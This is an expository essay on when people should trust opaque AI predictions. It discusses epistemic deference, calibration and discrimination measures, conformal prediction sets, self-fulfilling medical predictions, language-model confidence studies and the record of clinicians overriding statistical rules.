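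The comparison with drugs has limits. A company can replace a model overnight, whereas aspirin remains the same molecule. Many studies of AI also measure only whether its predictions come true, while drug trials usually measure what happens to patients. London himself asks for trials that compare AI systems with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. Other philosophers reply, using his phrase, that preferring the most accurate black box may itself be a "lethal prejudice" if doctors make better use of a less accurate system that they can interpret. Whether they do depends on how doctors behave, and the answer may differ for each system.

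*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly adopt reliabilism when they use machine learning, but that some uses need a moral justification as well as a good track record.

### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain would worry about the accumulation of opaque systems even if each one had a good record. He says that people who accept an answer without knowing why it works take on "intellectual debt". They can use the answer now and work out the reason later, as they did with aspirin, but they may never work it out.

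Relying on a system's track record is risky partly because the record covers only the kinds of situation that have already come up. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. The recogniser's successes on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

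Systems also affect one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used textbook on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. He worked out that seller A always charged 0.9983 times seller B's price, while seller B charged 1.27059 times seller A's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, which would raise a $50 price above $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Each rule is easy to understand and harmless on its own. Zittrain expects less predictable results from thousands of opaque models that use each other's outputs. A good record for each system is weak evidence of how they will behave in combination, and even ten systems make 45 pairs.

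He adds that a theory gives people early warning, because they can notice when it stops fitting the facts. The history of mastectomy suggests that the warning can come very late. Still, Zittrain does not want people to reject every unexplained answer. He proposes a public balance sheet that records where institutions depend on such answers, and he wants researchers to have access to the data and algorithms behind them. Researchers could then try to explain the riskiest answers first, since a health prediction deserves more effort than a machine-made pizza recipe, which can stay unexplained.

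### When the verdict replaces one's own reasons

Even if a system's record is good and still current, the user has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when someone recognises an authority, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons rather than be added to them, a view called preemptionism. Rico Hauswald has since argued that some AI systems can be authorities of this sort. Some definitions exclude AI systems because they require an authority to hold beliefs and communicate reasons, but others require only that it be in a much better position to get the answer right.

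*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the case for preemptionism about AI before rejecting it. The main support is the track-record argument that mixing your own judgement into the verdict of a more reliable source tends to make you less accurate.

Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally common. Only the system is right in 18% of cases and only the doctor in 8%, so they disagree in 26%. The doctor will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the system, but only 85% of the time if she goes with her own view in a random half of the disagreements.

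But her opinion still carries information. Under the same assumptions, the system is right about 97% of the time when she agrees with it and only 69% of the time when she doesn't. A strict preemptionist who has set her own view aside would be 90% confident either way. If a treatment is dangerous enough to require 80% confidence, the doctor should treat when her judgment and the system's output both support it, and hold off when only the system's output does. She can do better still if she can tell when she is likely to be right and the system wrong, for instance because she knows that the person whose evening the system predicted has just broken a leg.

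Lange thinks opacity strengthens the usual objections to preemptionism. An authority may have missed something the user knows, and a user impressed by a system's accuracy may assume that it has already taken her evidence into account. A human expert faced with a case beyond his competence may hesitate or contradict himself, but many systems give no such sign. (A well-calibrated probability would help.) A doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts a colleague's verdict can usually learn something about his reasons, whereas an opaque system gives her only the verdict.

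### Lange's rule

Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which the user treats the output as a weighty reason and considers it along with her other reasons. He turns this into a rule that she should defer unless any of four conditions holds, in which case she should withhold or reconsider deference.

Take a hypothetical patient with a dark patch on the sole of her foot. An app that classifies photographs of skin rates it benign, and her family doctor has to decide whether to refer her to a specialist. Each of Lange's conditions could apply:

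- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated. The app's developers tested it on moles on people's backs and arms, and the skin of the sole is different.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring error. An audit found that the app misses more melanomas on dark skin, and this patient has dark skin.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees. A dermatologist who has seen a magnified image of the patch finds it suspicious.
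- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. The patient says that the patch has doubled in size since the spring, and the app received a single photograph.

Any of these would be a reason for the doctor not to treat "benign" as final. The rule doesn't specify how much weight she should still give the app's result. Lange suggests giving the system the new information or weighing her own reasons against its conclusion, but he doesn't say how to weigh them. Here the decision to refer is fairly easy, because a needless referral does much less harm than a missed melanoma.

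A doctor can apply the condition about overlooked evidence without knowing how a system processes its inputs if she knows that some of the evidence was never entered. In this case, she knows that nobody gave the app the history of the patch. If she had given a language model the patient's whole file, she would find it much harder to tell which evidence had not affected its answer.

Suppose instead that the patient has an ordinary mole on her back and none of the conditions holds. Under both Lange's rule and preemptionism, the doctor should defer. Most of Lange's conditions are also compatible with preemptionism. Whether the case falls within the validated domain, whether the system has shown a pattern of errors, and whether authorities disagree all bear on whether the system should be treated as an authority, and a preemptionist can accept that a source may lose that standing. Only the condition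 about overlooked evidence clearly lets the doctor's own reasons about the mole count against the verdict.

Lange answers that deference under his rule is strong by default but "defeasible", meaning that new reasons can overturn it. The doctor has to keep looking at moles herself, or she would never notice that a condition applied. He argues that this helps to preserve her skills and gives people a reason, independent of moral or political values, to keep human oversight. So in ordinary cases the rule mostly affects whether she keeps examining moles rather than what she concludes. That difference is real, but it depends on doctors continuing to look. A doctor who has found no reason to question the app on a thousand moles may stop looking closely, whatever the rule requires, and Lange offers no evidence that following it would prevent this.

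The rule also doesn't fully follow the total-evidence view as he defines it. If the output were one reason among others, the doctor's own opinion should change her confidence in every case, as it did in the 97% and 69% example. Under the rule, her opinion matters only when she has found an exception. This makes the rule easier to follow, but it ignores some information.

Lange expects few current systems to qualify for default deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks of its reliability and some way for users to notice when a condition applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

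### Understanding, and explaining without the mechanism

A doctor can be justified in believing a network's prediction that a mole is dangerous without understanding why the mole is dangerous. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 article that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence linking the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's complexity. She calls this "link uncertainty". Dermatologists already have a lot of evidence connecting the look of a mole with cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even though it is opaque. Wu and Zhang's face classifier has no such evidence behind it, so even an engineer who could follow every step of it would have no reason to think that it had found anything about crime.

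Sullivan's argument explains why two equally opaque models can differ so much in scientific value. It is less useful to a doctor with a single surprising result. She may have evidence that appearance matters in general and still not know which features of this mole led to the output, or whether they were features of the mole at all.

Explanations might fill that gap, and Esposito argues that they don't have to reveal the mechanism. In *Transparency versus explanation* (2021), she points out that people explain their decisions without disclosing what their neurons did. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, she describes explanations as "reformulations", new statements that give a listener something to understand, question or dispute. A customer and an auditor may need different explanations. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), she adds that a finished black box can be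 explained this way, so the system doesn't have to be made simpler, and perhaps less accurate.

For some purposes this might be enough. If the bank told Lucie that late card payments in her early twenties had lowered her score, she could check the dates and dispute them. But if the score had actually depended on the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, the explanation would still make sense to her, and she would dispute the wrong thing. Esposito accepts that a successful explanation shows only that users can make sense of what the machine communicates, and that they may still use it wrongly. The bank could test whether the late payments mattered by removing them from Lucie's file and running SmartCredit again.

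## What a predicted probability says and what it leaves out

Lucie's bank could check SmartCredit's scores without an explanation of how it produces them. The bank could convert the scores into probabilities of repayment, then wait to see who repays. With thousands of borrowers, it could find out whether those probabilities are calibrated.

### Calibration and what it misses

Let X be what the system knows about a case, f(X) the probability it gives, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call f calibrated if, for every value α that it outputs,

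E[Y | f(X) = α] = α.

E stands for the average. The stated probability has to match the observed frequency at every number the system uses, not just overall.

Few cases get exactly the same probability, so researchers usually sort predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes the standard calculation, called the expected calibration error. Researchers find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of events that happened, then average the gaps across the bins. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and predictions that are too high can cancel out others in the same bin that are too low.

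A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Screening found cancer in about 0.6% of the Norwegian examinations, so software that gave every woman a probability of 0.6% would have been calibrated. But a radiologist could not use it to decide whom to recall, because it lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. A constant forecast scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The AUC does not measure calibration, because halving every probability leaves the order of the cases, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

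The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y the outcome, so lower is better. When events are rare, though, the score can make a forecaster look better than they are. If 1% of people have a disease, someone who gives everyone a 1% chance of having it scores 0.0099, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always gets.

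A model can also be calibrated over a whole population but not for groups within it. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of falling ill, and 200 of them do. If 500 of the patients live in each of two districts, and 150 of those who fell ill came from the first and 50 from the second, the risk was 30% in the first district and 10% in the second. The model's prediction was right on average, but too low for the first district and too high for the second.

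*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found a possible case of this. The language model it tested was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions its average confidence was 75% to 85%, and in most of those it got every answer right. When the case description mixed signs of moderate Alzheimer-type decline with conflicting information that pointed to depression, its confidence was still 72.8%, but it got only four of nine answers right (44.4%). A model that was right 73% of the time would do this badly by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers picked this condition out of several because it was the worst, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that the model is overconfident in such cases.

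Checking more subgroups helps only up to a point, because every patient belongs to many groups (her age group, her hospital, people with her combination of illnesses), and the groups most like her contain the fewest people. *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?* (Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni, 2024) describes the need for individual answers as an old problem of probability, since people want to know about themselves and probability gives them averages.

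### What a flag means

Many systems give a warning instead of a probability, and people tend to overestimate how likely the warning is to be correct. For example, a test might catch 90% of people who have a disease and clear 95% of those who don't. If 1% of 10,000 people have the disease, the test flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 90 of the 585 flagged people are ill, so a flagged person has about a 15% chance of having the disease.

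A flag is strong evidence of illness, but the probability remains low because the illness is rare. Before the test, the odds of illness are 1 to 99. The test flags 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18 and makes them 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. That is a probability of 2/13, about 15.4%.

In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the odds of disease start at 1 to 4, and the same flag raises them to 18 to 4, a probability of about 82%. A hospital that used the 15% figure from a screening programme in this clinic would greatly underestimate the risk, even though the test had not changed. This is one reason a system calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another.

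Accuracy is a poor guide here. The test gives the right result for 9,495 of the 10,000 people, or about 95%, but calling everybody healthy would be right for 99%.

### When to act

A 15% chance of illness justifies treatment if it exceeds a threshold like the one for recalling a woman after a mammogram. Let C_F be the cost of treating someone who is not ill, and let C_M be the cost of not treating someone who is, which replaces the benefit of early detection in the mammogram case. If the probability of illness is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and not treating has an expected cost of p × C_M. Treating is therefore better when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

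If a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 9, the threshold is 1/10, and a doctor should treat a flagged patient. If each does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1/2, and she should not. The totals for the 10,000 people support the same decisions. In the first case, treating everyone who is flagged results in 585 units of harm, 495 from treating healthy people and 90 from the ten missed cases, while treating nobody results in 900. In the second, treating everyone who is flagged results in 505 units and treating nobody results in 100.

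A person the test doesn't flag still has a risk of about 0.1%, because ten of the 9,415 unflagged people are ill. The result can therefore change a doctor's decision only if her threshold for treatment is between 0.1% and 15.4%. Similarly, a calibration error affects her decision only if her threshold lies between the predicted risk and the true one. If the true risk for a flagged patient were 12%, a doctor with a threshold of 10% would still be right to treat, but one with a threshold of 14% would treat when she shouldn't.

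C_M is the cost of missing a case, assuming that action would have helped. If treatment does nothing for the patient, missing the disease does her little harm, however probable the disease was.

### Prediction sets

When there are more than two possible answers, a system can return a set of them that is likely to contain the right one. Split conformal prediction builds such sets with a guarantee that holds even if the model is inaccurate.

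The method needs cases with known answers that were not in the model's training data, say 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses. It scores each patient by how badly the model's output fits the truth. A common choice of score, which Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) also use in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The 90th smallest of the 99 scores becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

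Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a new patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for bronchitis, 10% for heart failure and 5% for a blood clot in the lung, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

A simple argument about rank explains the choice of the 90th score. Adding the new patient's score for her true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, to the 99 old ones makes 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes her from the other patients, her score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the set contains her true diagnosis. The coverage (the probability that the set contains the true diagnosis) is therefore at least 90%, and if ties are impossible, it is also less than 91%. With n calibration cases, the gap between the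 lower and upper limits is 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine cases, a 90% guarantee would require the set to include every possible diagnosis.

Saying "nothing distinguishes her" assumes exchangeability, meaning that the hundred cases were equally likely to come in any order. Patients drawn at random from one population satisfy this assumption, but patients from a new hospital, or from the same hospital after a change in who gets referred, may not. Noorani and colleagues call the assumption fragile in practice and describe how collaboration can break it. In their system, a human expert proposes a set of answers and the AI revises it. As the expert learns where the AI is strong, she may propose different sets, so that the old calibration cases no longer represent the new ones.

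One of their algorithms deals with this by adjusting the threshold after each case. If the target is to miss one answer in ten, each miss raises the threshold by nine steps and each success lowers it by one, so the changes balance when a tenth of the cases are misses. This works only if the true answer arrives soon enough to be useful, which it would not for a prediction of five-year cancer risk.

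Even with exchangeability, the 90% is an average over patients. A system could cover 95% of 900 ordinary patients and only 45% of 100 patients with a rare condition, which is 855 plus 45 patients, or exactly 90% of the 1,000. For a patient with the rare condition, the set is then more likely than not to be wrong, even though the guarantee holds. The 90% is also an average over possible batches of calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases, a particular hospital's coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

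A hospital can calibrate separately on each group it can identify and obtain a guarantee for each one. This requires enough cases in every group, so it can't provide a guarantee for a single patient.

### A correct prediction of the wrong thing

A 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues shows how a correct prediction can mislead. It describes models meant to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which it could safely treat at home. The models rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given such patients intensive care.

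Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home, while the risk for other patients is 10%. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk for the patients with asthma. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends these patients home, and 20% of them die. The 5% was a calibrated prediction of the risk of death under the usual treatment. The hospital needed the risk without intensive care, but its records contained almost no patients with asthma who had gone without it.

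Caruana's team decided not to use a neural network, even though it was more accurate than the interpretable models, because it might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody would notice. Testing it on more patients from the same records would not have exposed such patterns, because they would have held for those patients too.

A prediction can also have the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for medical need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised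 the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found this by comparing the scores with the number of chronic conditions each patient had. Comparing predicted with actual costs could not have exposed it. Most of the disparity disappeared when they changed the target to include health as well as cost. The number of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for need, though a closer one than cost.

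### Care withheld from patients predicted to die

Véliz's complaint that a refusal can make a prediction come true applies equally to medicine. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because their outlook is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited from it.

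Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When everyone is treated, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months, and the model predicts 60% and 40% accordingly. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and only 20 of them survive, while survival in the other group stays the same, so 20 more people die. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

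The same rise in AUC would have been good news at a hospital that had previously treated nobody, because it would have meant that the newly treated patients, who already had the better outlook, were surviving more often. AUC alone is therefore not enough to tell the two situations apart.

A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But retraining the model, the obvious repair, can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The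 hospital also refuses it to other patients with the same history. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, its estimate for such patients falls to 0%. Doctors may have become much better at using ECMO in the meantime, but the new records contain no evidence of this because these patients never receive the treatment.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 70% risk, and doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent half the expected cases. Only 35 patients then develop dangerously low blood pressure. The model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two, and a hospital might switch it off for that reason, even though it helped prevent 35 cases.

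Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result that if a model is calibrated on the old records and the hospital changes its treatment because of it, the model can stay calibrated only if the change makes no difference to outcomes. In any group whose treatment changed, the old survival rate equalled the prediction. If the new rate equals it too, the change has neither raised nor lowered that group's survival rate.

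The theorem assumes a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. With many features, gains and losses among patients with the same prediction could cancel out and leave the model calibrated. The theorem also assumes that treatment affects the predicted outcome. A hospital that uses a survival forecast to help a family plan, without changing the patient's care, can reasonably want the forecast to stay calibrated.

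Both papers recommend that researchers predict what will happen under each available treatment, which the pneumonia model did not do. The best data for this come from randomised trials. Researchers who use ordinary records have to assume they know every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others didn't. Both papers favour testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen hospitals or care teams and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients elsewhere. Balcarcel and colleagues concede that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

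### How sure language models claim to be

A user can ask a language model how confident it is in an answer and get a number between 0 and 100. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not match how often the model is correct. Researchers test whether it does by asking the model questions with known answers and requesting a confidence score for each answer.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89 percentage points on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5 answered 25.3% correctly, with an error of 50. The top model on the leaderboard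 of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* now gets 54.8% right, with an error of 39. The next two get 46.5% and 46.4% right, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust its confidence.

These figures probably overstate how overconfident models are in general, because contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. Even a forecaster that is right about 80% of the questions it rates at 80% will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions and for models closely related to them.

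ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, avoided this by writing 200 new multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who picks one of the four options at random and states a confidence of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and Claude was underconfident on all four types of question. The paper concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but this is weak support for it, since the two leaders have the same score to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

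The same stated confidence can mean different things from different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit by the company Toryx, tested models on reading values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but their accuracy was 97.1% and 84.3% respectively. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time, with an average stated confidence of only 89.3%. When the task was to find facts in a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 82.9%, and to 78.9% when the folder also held irrelevant files. Good calibration on charts is therefore no reason to expect good calibration on documents. The test was small, with 34 underlying chart questions and 41 on documents, and Sánchez reports that some of its conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.

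In a recent mathematics study, a model greatly overestimated its chances of solving open problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%) in almost three weeks of attempts. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning 50% to every problem.

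The model's choice of problems does not explain its overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time even if it chose the questions based on those forecasts. This need not hold if the choice depends on the results, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam, which selected questions that models had failed. The probabilities still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose the 17 rated highest. But the evidence that the ranking is useful is much weaker than the evidence of overconfidence, because the model solved only nine problems, several of them linked.

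Forecasts of real events look better. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents predicted the tournament's matches, and all four were underconfident. The results they favoured happened more often than they had predicted, with calibration errors between 0.068 and 0.116. Part of this may be luck, because favourites also did better at this World Cup than the bookmakers' odds implied. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities models gave to football results, but it averaged the probabilities from seven model versions before checking them, which can hide each version's errors. It also asked the models for an overall confidence. The result a model rated most likely happened in 49.8% of the matches where this confidence was lowest and 73.1% of those where it was highest. As in the mathematics study, the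 confidence was useful for ranking predictions even though it was not a probability of being right.

Missing information is particularly dangerous because a model may remain confident without it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on 500 medical questions, including versions for which the correct answer was not available. Some models declined to choose, while others still gave wrong answers with high confidence. A similar problem can arise when a patient leaves out a symptom, perhaps without realising it, and the model may not detect the omission.

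Part of the trouble seems to be how models put their confidence into words. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated with the probabilities they had assigned to the words of their answers. On a hard multiple-choice test where the models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above those probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal calculations contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that this information is almost unrelated to what determines the confidence the model states. Bringing the two into line reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven, but doing so requires access to the model's internals.

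Developers can also train for calibration. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reduced the expected calibration error of a language model from 0.174 to 0.053 by training it on past forecasts and their outcomes.

A user with no such access can record the model's stated probabilities and results, then use that record to correct later predictions. In the mathematics study, the model solved three of the 61 problems it rated between 50% and 69%, and six of the 25 it rated between 70% and 89%. A mathematician who trusted those small samples could read the first range as about 5% and the second as about 24%. The decision to act should be based on the corrected figure. If an attempt is worth making only when the chance of success is above 10%, a stated 60% is a reason to leave the problem alone. Showing people better probabilities does not necessarily make their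 decisions more accurate, as Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The correction also holds only for problems of this kind and this version of the model, so the mathematician has to start a new record when OpenAI replaces it.

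## When a person can improve on a machine's prediction

A user can learn from a good record how often a system has been right, but she may also have information about today's case that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An actuarial table, which turns past frequencies into predictions, gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday. If he has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows about it should overrule the table.

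Meehl's book is better known for its evidence in favor of statistical rules. He collected studies that compared such rules with clinicians, specialists who judge each case from experience, and found that the rules were seldom worse and often much better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest of these studies. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board by giving them 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, and adding up the results. His rule was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% of the time when it predicted a violation. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one prison psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for another, although the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain" and the rule had no such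 option.

Later reviews supported Meehl's conclusion. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, roughly level in 48%, and clearly behind in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

### Why the rule usually wins

Recht argues that these results follow almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. Suppose the clinician and the rule receive the same facts, and sort people into groups whose facts are identical. Let q be the share of a group for whom the event happens, and S(p, y) the score for predicting p when the outcome is y. The group's average score is

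q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0),

so the best prediction p depends only on q and the scoring method. A rule that knows q can't be beaten by anyone who has only the same facts.

For example, if 30 of 100 parolees with identical records reoffend, predicting that none will is correct for 70 of them. A clinician who picks out 20 as dangerous using only the records can expect to be correct for 6 of those 20 and 56 of the other 80, or 62 in all.

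A person can therefore improve on the rule in two ways. First, the rule may have q wrong, perhaps because the population has changed since the rule was last updated, and the person can correct it. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Second, the person may know a fact that the rule leaves out, such as the broken leg.

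Imagined exceptions feel much like real ones. Suppose Glotz stays at home on 10 Fridays in 100, so that always predicting the cinema is right 90 times. A friend overrules the table on eight Fridays because Glotz looks tired or has essays to mark. If he stays at home on six of those eight, she raises the number of correct predictions to 94. If he stays at home on only three, she lowers it to 88, even though her hunches are informative, since he stays at home on 37.5% of the Fridays she picks and only 10% overall. In that second case, she would have done better to lower the probability of the cinema on those Fridays from 90% to about 62% and still predict the cinema.

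An override improves accuracy only if the new information makes the machine's answer more likely wrong than right. This threshold changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as it did for recalling women after a mammogram. Meehl therefore wanted to count how often clinicians were right when they said that a case was different. He would ignore them and give the actuary "the final word" if they still did worse than the table.

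Recht points out that Meehl's comparison covers only questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and that it relies on averages. A doctor or a judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out, and the person in front of them cares more about her own case than about the average. These are good reasons to question what the system predicts and how people score it. But they don't make a clinician's feeling that a case is special more reliable, and a doctor who wrongly sees an exception also harms an individual patient. Meehl never proposed doing without clinicians, and he thought them indispensable for open-ended questions.

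An opaque system makes exceptions harder to recognise. Anyone could read Burgess's 21 factors and see what was missing. A doctor using a neural network can check which data went in, but not how much each item affected the prediction. The same difficulty limited Lange's condition about overlooked evidence.

### Counting right and wrong overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, turn this kind of counting into a general framework for yes-or-no questions. They give each case three digits, for the person's first judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a 101 case, the person was right and overrode a machine that was wrong. In a 010 case, the person also overrode the machine, but the person was wrong and the machine was right.

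Suppose that whenever the person and the machine agree, the final decision follows them. The patterns 001 and 110 then never occur. Writing N for the number of cases with each pattern, the team's correct decisions minus the machine's are

(N₀₁₁ + N₁₀₁ + N₁₁₁) − (N₀₁₀ + N₀₁₁ + N₁₁₁) = N₁₀₁ − N₀₁₀.

The team therefore beats the machine exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. It beats the person alone exactly when N₀₁₁ is greater than N₁₀₀, which means the machine's predictions lead her to abandon more wrong answers than right ones. Synergy requires both conditions.

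Campagner and colleagues applied this to data from seven studies of clinicians. In each study, the clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision.

| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides (101) | Wrong overrides (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
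| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Bleeding risk, bowel video | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation, capsule video | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the knee study, radiologists overrode the machine wrongly 238 times and rightly 202 times, and the team did worse than the machine would have done alone. If each override had been equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. In the colorectal study, right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by almost four to one. The machine also corrected the endoscopists 827 times and misled them 540 times, so the team did better than either the machine or the endoscopists alone.

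Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly better than the machine to begin with. The other four seem to have lacked synergy because clinicians kept most of their wrong answers when the machine was right (84% among the knee radiologists). When the clinicians were right and the machine was wrong, they kept their answer in roughly 85% to 91% of cases, so they hadn't stopped correcting it. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, who nonetheless call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a much better machine erodes people's willingness to correct it.

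In the three endoscopy studies with simulated AI, clinicians who started with a wrong answer accepted the machine's correct one in 37% of cases for bleeding risk, 34% for inflammation and 34% for ulcerative colitis. The rates were similar, but clinicians were more accurate than the machine only in the colitis study. When a machine is more accurate, people have fewer of its errors to catch, so a larger share of their overrides will be mistakes unless they override more selectively.

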